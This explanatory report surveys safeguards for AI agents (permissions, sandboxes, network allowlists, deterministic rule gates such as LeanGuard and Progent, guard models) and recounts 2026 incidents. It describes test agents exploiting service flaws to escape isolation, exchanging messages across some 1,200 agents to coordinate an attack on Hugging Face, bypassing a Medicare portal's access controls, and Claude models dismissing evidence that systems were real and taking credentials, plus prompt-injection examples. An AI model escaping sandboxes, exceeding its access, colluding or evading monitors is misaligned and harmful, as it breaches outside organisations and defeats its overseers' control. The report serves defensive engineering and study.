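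The confirmation rule has a less obvious fault. The policy requires the user to confirm the exact content of the change, but the flag records only that the assistant restated who the patient is and that the user said yes. An agent could confirm the right patient and then write the wrong dose, even if the gate were proven to enforce this rule every time.

Schneider saw the same gap in his own small example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The ban works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way the program can send something, and some of those may be deep inside the system. He recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, testing it on particular scenarios, or building a prototype and observing its behavior, then comparing the results with the informal requirement.

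Human review is the most direct remedy, and Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly because people can read it. Review does catch errors. According to a note in their code, an earlier version blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one, and they replaced it. But they kept the "stat" requirement, even though another note states that it does not follow from the written policy. A reviewer who reads one rule at a time can easily approve two that make no sense together, and a programmer may not know that routine orders are the normal case in a hospital.

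Tests on examples make the intention of the rules concrete. The test author lists actions that the gate should allow and others that it should block, preferably close to the boundary, and runs them through the rules before any agent does. For the confirmation rule, one test would change the dose after the user has said yes. The gate should block this write, but the Cedar rule as described would allow it. A test of an ordinary "routine" order would also have exposed the priority problem. Tests find only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for, so it helps if someone other than the rules' author writes them.

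Keeping each rule narrow makes both jobs easier. Schneider advises building a policy from a collection of simple rules and rejecting any action that breaks any of them, because people struggle to understand one large rule. But a set of narrow rules can still fail to prevent what the user is worried about. The email assistant's rule caps payments to any one recipient at $1,000 a day, so an agent could spend $100,000 without breaking it by paying a hundred recipients $1,000 each. If the user was concerned about the size of the loss, a second rule is needed to cap the daily total. Ray's restricted language can express that rule too, but someone must first notice that it is missing.

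## Limiting what the system can reach

If the assistant pays bills from an account that holds only $1,500, it cannot lose $100,000, even if nobody thought of capping its daily total. Limits on access work regardless of what the agent decides or what instructions it has picked up from a stranger's email, and enforcing them doesn't require judging what a message means. But they are blunt, because someone sets them before the agent starts work and each one also rules out things the user might have wanted.

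### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. To find out when the plumber is coming, the email assistant has to search the user's messages, but it doesn't need to send any or access the user's bank account. If it has read-only access during that task, a hidden instruction cannot make it forward a message or pay a bill. However, a task can change partway through. The plumber's message may ask for a deposit, and the assistant then has to stop and request payment access. A user who gets many such requests may grant everything permanently, which removes the limit.

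A reviewer should check the agent's permissions in the bank's and email provider's settings, since the agent's prompt shows only which permissions somebody intended it to have. The reviewer can then sign in with the agent's credentials and try to make a small payment. If the bank accepts it, the limit is not in force.

A credential is the password, key or token that a service uses to recognise whoever is asking. Many last for months and give access to everything the user can reach. A short-lived credential limited to one task might let the assistant pay only the plumber, up to $400, for the next ten minutes, so anyone who steals it gets little. Short-lived credentials also help with the revocation rule, because the user's software can stop issuing new ones and the last one expires within ten minutes, although a gate is still needed for those ten minutes. The drawbacks are that someone has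 to run the service that issues the credentials, which itself becomes a target, and that a long task fails if its credential expires midway.

To check this control, a reviewer can try to use an expired credential, try to pay the electrician with the plumber's credential, and search the agent's files and logs for long-lived passwords. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends keeping keys outside the agent's environment during security tests of the company's models. A separate program can add the key to each outgoing request, so the agent uses it without holding it.

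### Isolated environments and network limits

An agent that writes code can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds only what the task requires. For example, if the agent writes a program to add up a year's invoices, the program can run on a copy of the invoices with no access to bank credentials or a mailbox, so a mistake damages only the copy.

Sandboxes vary in strength. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which gives a program fewer ways to escape, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. With either kind, the agent cannot continue if it needs a file that was not put in the sandbox.

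Reviewing a sandbox's configuration can reveal mistakes, but testing whether the sandbox holds requires an attempted escape. Anthropic asks its outside testers to do both before an evaluation, with the model under test attempting the escape. During the attempt, people supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, particularly if the agent will later have thousands of runs in which it could escape. Anderson gave a similar warning about failed attempts by human teams.

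A network allowlist names the addresses a system may contact and blocks all others. The assistant's list could contain just its mail provider and the user's bank, which would stop code in the sandbox from sending data anywhere else. The rule on approved recipients would still be needed to limit whom the assistant emails, because every message leaves through the same permitted provider.

Allowlists are hardest to use when an agent's job is to search the web, because a list long enough to be useful will probably include sites where the agent can submit text as well as read it. OpenAI's agents used more than ten outside websites to exchange messages during a test that restricted them from posting online, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, which relays a Reuters investigation. OpenAI has acknowledged one such case, on a German wiki,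 according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

A reviewer can test an allowlist by trying to reach an unlisted address from inside the agent's environment. That test misses indirect routes, so the reviewer also needs to look for permitted services that will fetch content from unlisted addresses on request. The agent should have no control over the equipment that blocks the connection.

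### Spending limits and rate limits

The $1,500 balance works as a spending limit if the bank allows no overdraft and the account does not refill automatically. A rate limit restricts how far a mistake spreads before someone notices. Limited to 20 emails an hour, a hijacked assistant could still send 480 before a user who checks once a day found out.

These limits also block unusually large but legitimate actions, such as paying a deposit on a flat or sending a change of address to 300 people. They have to count all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate $1,500 allowances can spend $15,000. A reviewer can use a test account to check whether the agent can exceed the limit by a dollar, and whether starting a second copy provides a new allowance.

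### Keeping tests away from the internet

Developers often switch off an agent's other safeguards and give it a chance to do harm, so they can measure what the model is capable of. Such a test should not touch anything real, so the assistant would get a mock bank, invented correspondents and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages. Developers should also check that invented names don't match real ones, because in one of the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

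Separation makes tests less realistic, and it can make them impossible to complete if they depend on something outside. An agent may then look for a way out. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved within its limits, and to write those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Before every run, a reviewer should check the separation by trying to connect to the internet from the test machine, because someone may have changed the configuration since the last run.

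### Boundaries that failed in 2026

OpenAI's case is the best documented. In July the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, seeking better test results.

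METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages through the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As METR understands it, the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. METR took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information.

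OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a credential that many tests had shared, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents got back online through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

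Another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 18 June when it bypassed the access controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got into files there. OpenAI learned of this in August, during a wider review that followed the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. It told the responsible agency on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI and the government say they have no evidence that the agent read patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and also asked why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

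Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' security skills. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious of the three cases, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

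On 30 October, WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers, noticed someone extracting customer records through an internal sales tool. A security researcher then came forward to say that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The claim that it escaped rests on the researcher's account.

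On 20 October, about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, the firm behind the prompt injection test for Anthropic, probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs had given them an unsolvable task and told them never to give up. It later moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

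The table counts time from the first known unauthorised access to the affected organisation.

| Case | Boundary assumed | Control absent or misconfigured | Time until discovery | Time until those affected knew | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Test agents could fetch software packages and nothing else | The package service had unknown flaws and did not keep its users apart | 8 days until OpenAI's alert | 9 days until OpenAI's notice; Hugging Face had announced the breach itself after 5 | Virtual machines, two separate network barriers, removal of the package service |
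| OpenAI and Medicare, June | The agent would stay within the portal's public pages | The portal's access controls did not stop the agent, and no alarm led to its discovery | 6 to 11 weeks | 12 weeks | Technical help from OpenAI; an Australian taskforce to review the breach |
| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | Test machines had no internet access | The connection was open, and nobody checked it adequately before the runs | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days after discovery, though Anthropic could not reach one organisation at first | No internet by default, a check before each run, live monitoring |
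| Anthropic's fourth case, January | Test machines had no internet access | The connection was open | 6 to 8 months | At least as long as discovery | The same measures |
| WorkOS, October | The agent could not leave a researcher's test environment | The environment did not contain the agent, and WorkOS's internal tool was open to the internet | 5 days, by WorkOS | 8 days until WorkOS's public notice | WorkOS closed public access to the tool |

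### Isolation and its configuration

Anthropic's four cases provide little evidence about how well isolation works, because the models had an open internet connection and did not have to break out of anything. One attempted connection from each test machine would have shown that it could reach the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had been in place, which is plausible because the models used that open connection.

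Gaps in coverage also contributed to the failure. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other firms, where it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the way the environment was configured.

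In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic replayed one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much as before until the evidence became unambiguous. The missing barrier made the incident possible, but the model's behavior also shows that training is a poor substitute for such a barrier.

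OpenAI's barrier, by contrast, existed and partly worked. Its network controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent got out through a service that the controls permitted. This shows a weakness in isolation itself. A sandbox with any connection is only as secure as the services it connects to, and agents can now find flaws in them that the services' makers don't know about. OpenAI can fairly say that no update would have fixed such a flaw in advance. It also had a good reason to switch off the safeguards it uses in its products, because it was measuring what the models could do.

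Other parts of the failure came from ordinary mistakes in design and maintenance. Many agents shared the same service, and until early July many of them also shared the same credential. At least one container escape, on 19 July, relied on an operating-system flaw that was already public. OpenAI also resumed testing after fixing particular flaws, even though agents had just shown that they could take over the service. Its newer design is meant to hold even if any one machine or service is compromised, and it has independent network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster. METR's investigation did not cover these changes, so its findings are not evidence that they work.

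None of these cases involved an agent escaping from a machine with no connection at all. Such a machine would be safer, but it could not install a missing package or look anything up, and that restriction creates a security risk of its own. In May an OpenAI agent attacked the package service when its task depended on web links it could not open. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and this 22% made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some of Anthropic's models also looked elsewhere after they failed to reach their intended target. Checking that a task is possible therefore gives agents less reason to try to get past the boundary, but the boundary is still necessary.

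The delays in the table depend heavily on when someone searched the records. Hugging Face, WorkOS and Epoch noticed the activity themselves, but the Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July did not. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, India's Computer Emergency Response Team reported a similar pattern on 15 October, in which agents of unnamed developers had read Indian organisations' business records and none of the organisations had detected it.

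Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring about Anthropic's records but not about developers that have not searched theirs, so the known cases are a minimum.

Complete isolation would have prevented the Medicare breach, but it would also have made the agent's job of looking things up on the web impossible. The same is true of an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. The email assistant also needs outside access, to the mail provider and the bank. Tighter permissions can limit the damage it could do, but each email or payment it is still allowed to send needs to be checked.

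## Checking each action against fixed rules

A gate that applies only fixed rules uses no AI model and is deterministic, so the same call, facts and history always produce the same decision. Researchers have built several such gates, which differ mainly in what they check. Some check the details of a single call, while others check where the call's data came from or what happened before it.

### The path of one tool call

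*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an online shop. A customer asks to exchange an item, which leaves a price difference to settle. While looking up the order, the agent reads a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved everything. The agent then proposes a tool call that charges the difference to an attacker's gift card.

1. The program around the model passes the call to the gate instead of running it.
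2. The gate takes a snapshot of the shop's database, which shows who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. It ignores the planted note, because text that a tool returns never counts as evidence.
3. The gate evaluates the rules for exchanges. Two of them fail, because the gift card is not on the account and the customer has not confirmed this exchange.
4. The gate blocks the call and tells the agent which rules failed. The agent asks the customer, who confirms on a separate, trusted screen, and the gate allows the corrected call.
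5. The gate records the call before the tool runs and adds the outcome afterwards.

Recording the call before running it prevents duplicates. If the connection drops during a refund, the agent may get no confirmation that the refund went through and may try again. The gate can block the second attempt because it has already recorded the first.

The customer's confirmation applies only once, and only to the exact call shown on the screen. This closes the gap in Mondl and colleagues' confirmation rule for medical records.

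### Limits on a single call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. Pouring triggers one rule for a household robot. If the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, the robot must stop. The robot can therefore water a houseplant but cannot empty a mug over a laptop. A rule can also respond by asking the user, running a preset action or making the model reconsider.

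Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks with safe and hazardous versions. The agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and one rule about pouring stopped 96. The checks took a few milliseconds, while an average run took almost ten seconds. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of these hazards, and AgentSpec lets an action proceed if no rule applies to it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would stop hazards that nobody has described.

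*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) by default blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments. For example, a rule might let an agent that summarises a user's email post the summary only to that user's own account. The right limits depend on the task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

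A malicious email could trick that model into proposing a permission the attacker wants. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, as 6% of changes did in the tests.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, the system automatically approved every expansion of the limits, so the solver's comparison blocked none of them. Few attacks succeeded because GPT-4o usually drafted good limits, and when people also reviewed the limits, no attacks succeeded. Even ideal limits would not stop an attack that stays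 within them, such as a product listing written to make a shopping agent choose it over equally valid options.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential that stores an agent's limits. Before each call, a gate checks that the passport is active, that it lists this kind of action, and that the call breaks none of the rules for that action, such as a maximum payment. If the passport is invalid or the rules are unavailable, the gate refuses the call. It signs a record of every decision so that later tampering can be detected. Uchibeke reports a median time of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 decisions. The specification also lets the gate refer a call to a person, but the reference software does not yet do so. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that the passport identifies the agent, not the person giving it instructions. Someone who impersonates the user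 could therefore still use the agent's permissions.

Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which develops the passport, and tested it in a public competition with a simulated bank. In 879 attempts at a $5,000 prize, nobody extracted a payment, but the passport at that level allowed no payments. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a more informative later test, which replayed 4,371 attacks from the competition against 14 models. At the levels where the policy allowed some recipients and not others, the models made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs without the gate. With the gate, they made none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 payments still went through. Half of the forbidden payments came from 2 of the 790 competition sessions behind these runs, so the comparison depends on far fewer distinct attacks than one would expect from the totals.

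### Where the data came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks who chose an action's arguments, which limits on the arguments alone cannot do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or an address. A separate interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.

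Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at three. The plan has three steps: read the chat, extract the address, and send the message. A planted instruction in the chat cannot add a fourth step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the chat. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels reduce this risk because they let a policy block the third step if the address came from an untrusted source.

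That policy would also block the message if the address in the chat really were Bob's. The design also handles requests such as "do what Alice's email asks" poorly, because the privileged model has to plan without reading the email. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal structure and affects how well it does its tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that, although the plans use a restricted form of Python, the remaining features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

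CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "close every incident ticket before you finish". Nikolaou and colleagues check such rules against the plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of states and searches every path through it. If a path leaves a ticket open, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which revises the plan. Because the plan includes future steps, this check can enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, which a gate with access only to past actions cannot do. The search treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

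### The order of events

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. Its system, Agent-C, can require an agent to identify a customer before it opens an order, and can require that the order belong to that customer. Agent-C checks the rules while the model is still writing the tool call. A language model produces text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. When a partly written call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and makes the model choose a different continuation. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C waits for the complete call and asks for another if it breaks a rule.

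Kamath's team tested it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. With OpenAI's GPT-5, compliance with the rules on tool use rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed in line with the policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The second increase is more interesting because a system that releases only compliant calls should reach 100% compliance, but it could easily have completed fewer tasks.

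### LeanGuard's admission rule

LeanGuard, a preprint from November 2026, combines limits on arguments with rules about the sequence of actions, and adds a mathematical proof that the gate applies them correctly. Its policies contain three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in a class the agent may perform. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer owning the order. A prohibition blocks an action whatever else is true.

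Let *c* be everything the gate considers: the proposed call, the trusted facts and the history. Let *p*, *r* and *f* be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call. The gate's decision *D* is

*D*(*c*) = allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ …) ∧ *E*(*c*).

The gate allows a call if and only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and the gate evaluated all the relevant rules without an error. If nobody has written a permit for a tool, the first condition fails and the gate blocks any call to it.

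The last term, *E*(*c*), deals with missing facts. Suppose a rule prohibits refunds on disputed orders, and the record of disputes is unavailable. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and blocks the call. A program without this check might treat the order as undisputed and allow the refund.

Rules can check three things about the history: whether something was true at the previous relevant event, whether it has ever happened, and whether a condition has held continuously since some event. Whoever writes a rule can limit each check to a period or to one customer or order, so that reading one customer's order doesn't count as having read another's.

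The policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar's team first defined what the rules mean, separately from the program that evaluates them. They then proved that, for every policy and every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the formula above holds. This rules out, for example, a bug in how the program handles "since". Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so the proofs do not slow down individual calls.

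The proof does not show that the policy is right. A language model helped draft the Lean rules from written policies, and people corrected them. The proof also does not cover the software that reads the database or the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the shop tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong.

### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

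The researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a phone company. Their three policies had 45 rules for 43 tools. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The true number may be higher, because the team could not tell from the recordings whether customers had consented. With the gate, no forbidden call took effect. The researchers acknowledge that this zero follows from the design, since the same rules define what the gate blocks and what counts as forbidden.

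The gate's effect on task completion was not fixed in advance. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. Success fell more in the shop tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0%, but rose slightly in the airline and phone company tasks. In a repeat with one model and four runs of each task, the largest drop was again in the shop tasks, from 86.9% to 75.0%.

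DTap, the second benchmark, tests resistance to direct attacks, which give the harmful instruction straight to the agent, and indirect attacks, which hide it in material the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had made the deployment read-only, so the agents could look up a customer's records and public data but not change anything.

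| Field | Benign tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |
| Computer files | 22.2% → 3.0% | Not tested |
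| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

Telecom is the most favourable case, because its benign tasks rarely require the agent to change anything. In travel, finance and law, no attacks succeeded, but the agents also completed no benign tasks, so switching them off would have had the same result. In medicine, the gate blocked agents from registering patients, which made almost every later step impossible. A policy with carefully chosen write permissions would recover some of these tasks, but it would also let attackers do more, and the experiment does not show how much more.

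None of the 289 attacks that still succeeded used a tool call that changed a record. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and a gate on tool calls does not check replies.

### Correcting a blocked call

An agent that receives a refusal without a reason often repeats the same call. When LeanGuard named the failed rule and added a hint, the number of blocked calls on τ²-bench fell from 983 to 719. The share of blocked actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose slightly, from 5.5% to 9.1%, but most blocked actions still never went ahead.

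LeanGuard can also search for a correction itself. It tries a short list of edits that the policy's author considers faithful to the user's intent, and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend another 70, it might return 40. The proof shows only that the policy allows spending 40, so LeanGuard relies on the author's list to match what the user wants.

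The researchers tested this on recorded calls. Of 1,613 calls that the policy had denied, 252 failed because of the values in the call, the only kind of failure that an edit can fix. The search found a provably allowed edit for 88 of these (35%), in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on finished tasks is unknown. It is somewhat encouraging that in 22 cases the agent later made the same correction on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks.

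### Three conditions for a guarantee

A gate that checks each action against fixed rules provides a guarantee only if the rules are right, the facts it uses are true, and no consequential action bypasses it.

Getting the rules right is the hardest part. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this point, because Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people can easily get wrong. Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench with policies written by a language model. Calls that broke the Lean rules took effect in 2.6% of episodes, compared with 2.0% without any gate. The difference could be chance, and Progent was designed to stop hijacking rather than to apply a shop's returns policy. Still, the result shows that strict enforcement achieves little when the rules don't address the problem. LeanGuard's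 own rules had gaps too, and did not cover an agent that passes a customer to a human colleague too early, although the written policy did.

The facts must be current as well as true, so LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the version of the record that the customer approved.

The third condition depends on how developers install the gate. The Open Agent Passport relies on the surrounding software to call the gate before each tool runs. Progent can run as a proxy that relays calls between the agent and its outside tools. This setup needs no changes to the agent but leaves the agent's built-in tools unchecked. A reviewer can test this condition by listing every tool and trying a forbidden action through each one.

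### Actions whose effects the rules cannot predict

A command shell, which lets an agent run any program on a computer, makes all three conditions harder to meet. The gate receives the command as one request, and the command's text may not show what the program will do. If the computer holds the bank password, the program could also pay someone without calling the payment tool.

One way to check actions is to search commands for dangerous patterns. For example, AgentSpec flags code that fetches a page from an unapproved website and then prints it. In the AgentSpec paper, rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for risky code caught 87% of the test cases. The rules missed some cases because they recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples given to o1. A longer list of files would help, but patterns can still miss harmful code because there are many ways to write a program that deletes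 a file.

LeanGuard blocks any call whose effect it cannot determine. On DTap it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, almost half of them shell commands. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, where it could not determine what the trade would cost. Blocking these calls is the safer default, but it makes a shell nearly useless. Developers can replace the shell with narrow tools that rules can check, such as one that renames a file in a given folder. A programming agent usually needs more freedom, so its shell has to run in a sandbox.

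The effect of a robot's action depends on its surroundings. Moving forward two metres may be harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous at the top of a staircase. RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots controlled by language models, uses a separate, protected language model to turn general safety rules into formal conditions for the robot's current surroundings. A planner then changes any plan that violates those conditions. The final check is exact, but the conditions depend on a model's interpretation of the scene, so an error in that interpretation can make the robot follow the wrong rule.

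The response to a violation also needs more thought when the system is moving. In AgentSpec's driving tests, a rule generated by the o1 model stopped the car suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The hand-written rule took effect when the vehicle in front was within ten metres, and adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

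## Using a model to judge an agent's actions

The email assistant's rule on personal data needs a guard model because whether an email discloses personal data depends on the email's meaning. Pattern matching would miss some disclosures and block harmless emails, such as "Please deliver the sofa to 12 Mill Lane", which contains an address that the shop needs. If the gate first checks the recipient against the approved list, the guard model judges only emails to people who are not on the list, so it has fewer chances to be wrong.

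### What guard models read

The most familiar kind of guard model classifies the text of a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that stop people from getting dangerous chemistry information from Claude. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a check that uses little computing power on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of requests and added 3.5% to computing costs. Testers found no single technique (a "universal jailbreak") that got reasonably detailed answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions.

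Classifiers of this kind lose much of their accuracy when they judge agents. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used content classifier from Meta, on two sets of examples. It caught 85% of the violations in a small hand-made set of tool calls, but only 54% of the attackers' instructions in AgentDojo. It wrongly blocked about 10% of the permitted items in each set. *StepGuard* (2026) also reports that content classifiers perform poorly when the verdict depends on tools and earlier steps.

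Other guard models judge a proposed action in context, and their developers have to choose how much context to provide. In Claude Code, the guard model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the guard model to approve an action. It also removes tool results because attackers hide instructions in them. Without the tool results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the guard model cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Restoring the explanations and tool results made the guard model worse at catching agents that overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest such cases but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

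*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A separate agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. According to the paper, the two are separate because an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat a boundary as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

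A guard model can also judge a complete run, which helps it notice harm that builds up over many steps. But a gate needs an answer before each step takes effect, and a model that is good at one of these jobs may not be good at the other. *StepGuard* reports that AgentDoG, a guard model trained on complete runs, was better at judging runs than the general model it was built from, but worse at judging single steps. StepGuard's model, trained to do both, judged 83.0% of runs and 84.8% of steps correctly.

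### Predicting a violation before it happens

Some violations become likely well before they occur. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A gate that acts only at the ten-minute mark may be too late.

ProbGuard describes each moment with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often each combination of facts led to each other combination. In the paper's example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off lit it next in 31 of 184 recorded steps, so the model gives that step a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard adds a small amount to the count for every physically possible step, so that a step missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.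 The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. While the robot works, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a set threshold.

Suppose a robot outside the kitchen has a 20% chance of going back in any minute. When it leaves, the chance that it stays away for ten minutes is 0.8^10, or 11%, so the run is 89% likely to stay safe. After five minutes, the chance that it stays away for the other five is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the probability of safety has dropped to 67%. A monitor with a threshold of 70% would call the robot back at that point, five minutes before the limit.

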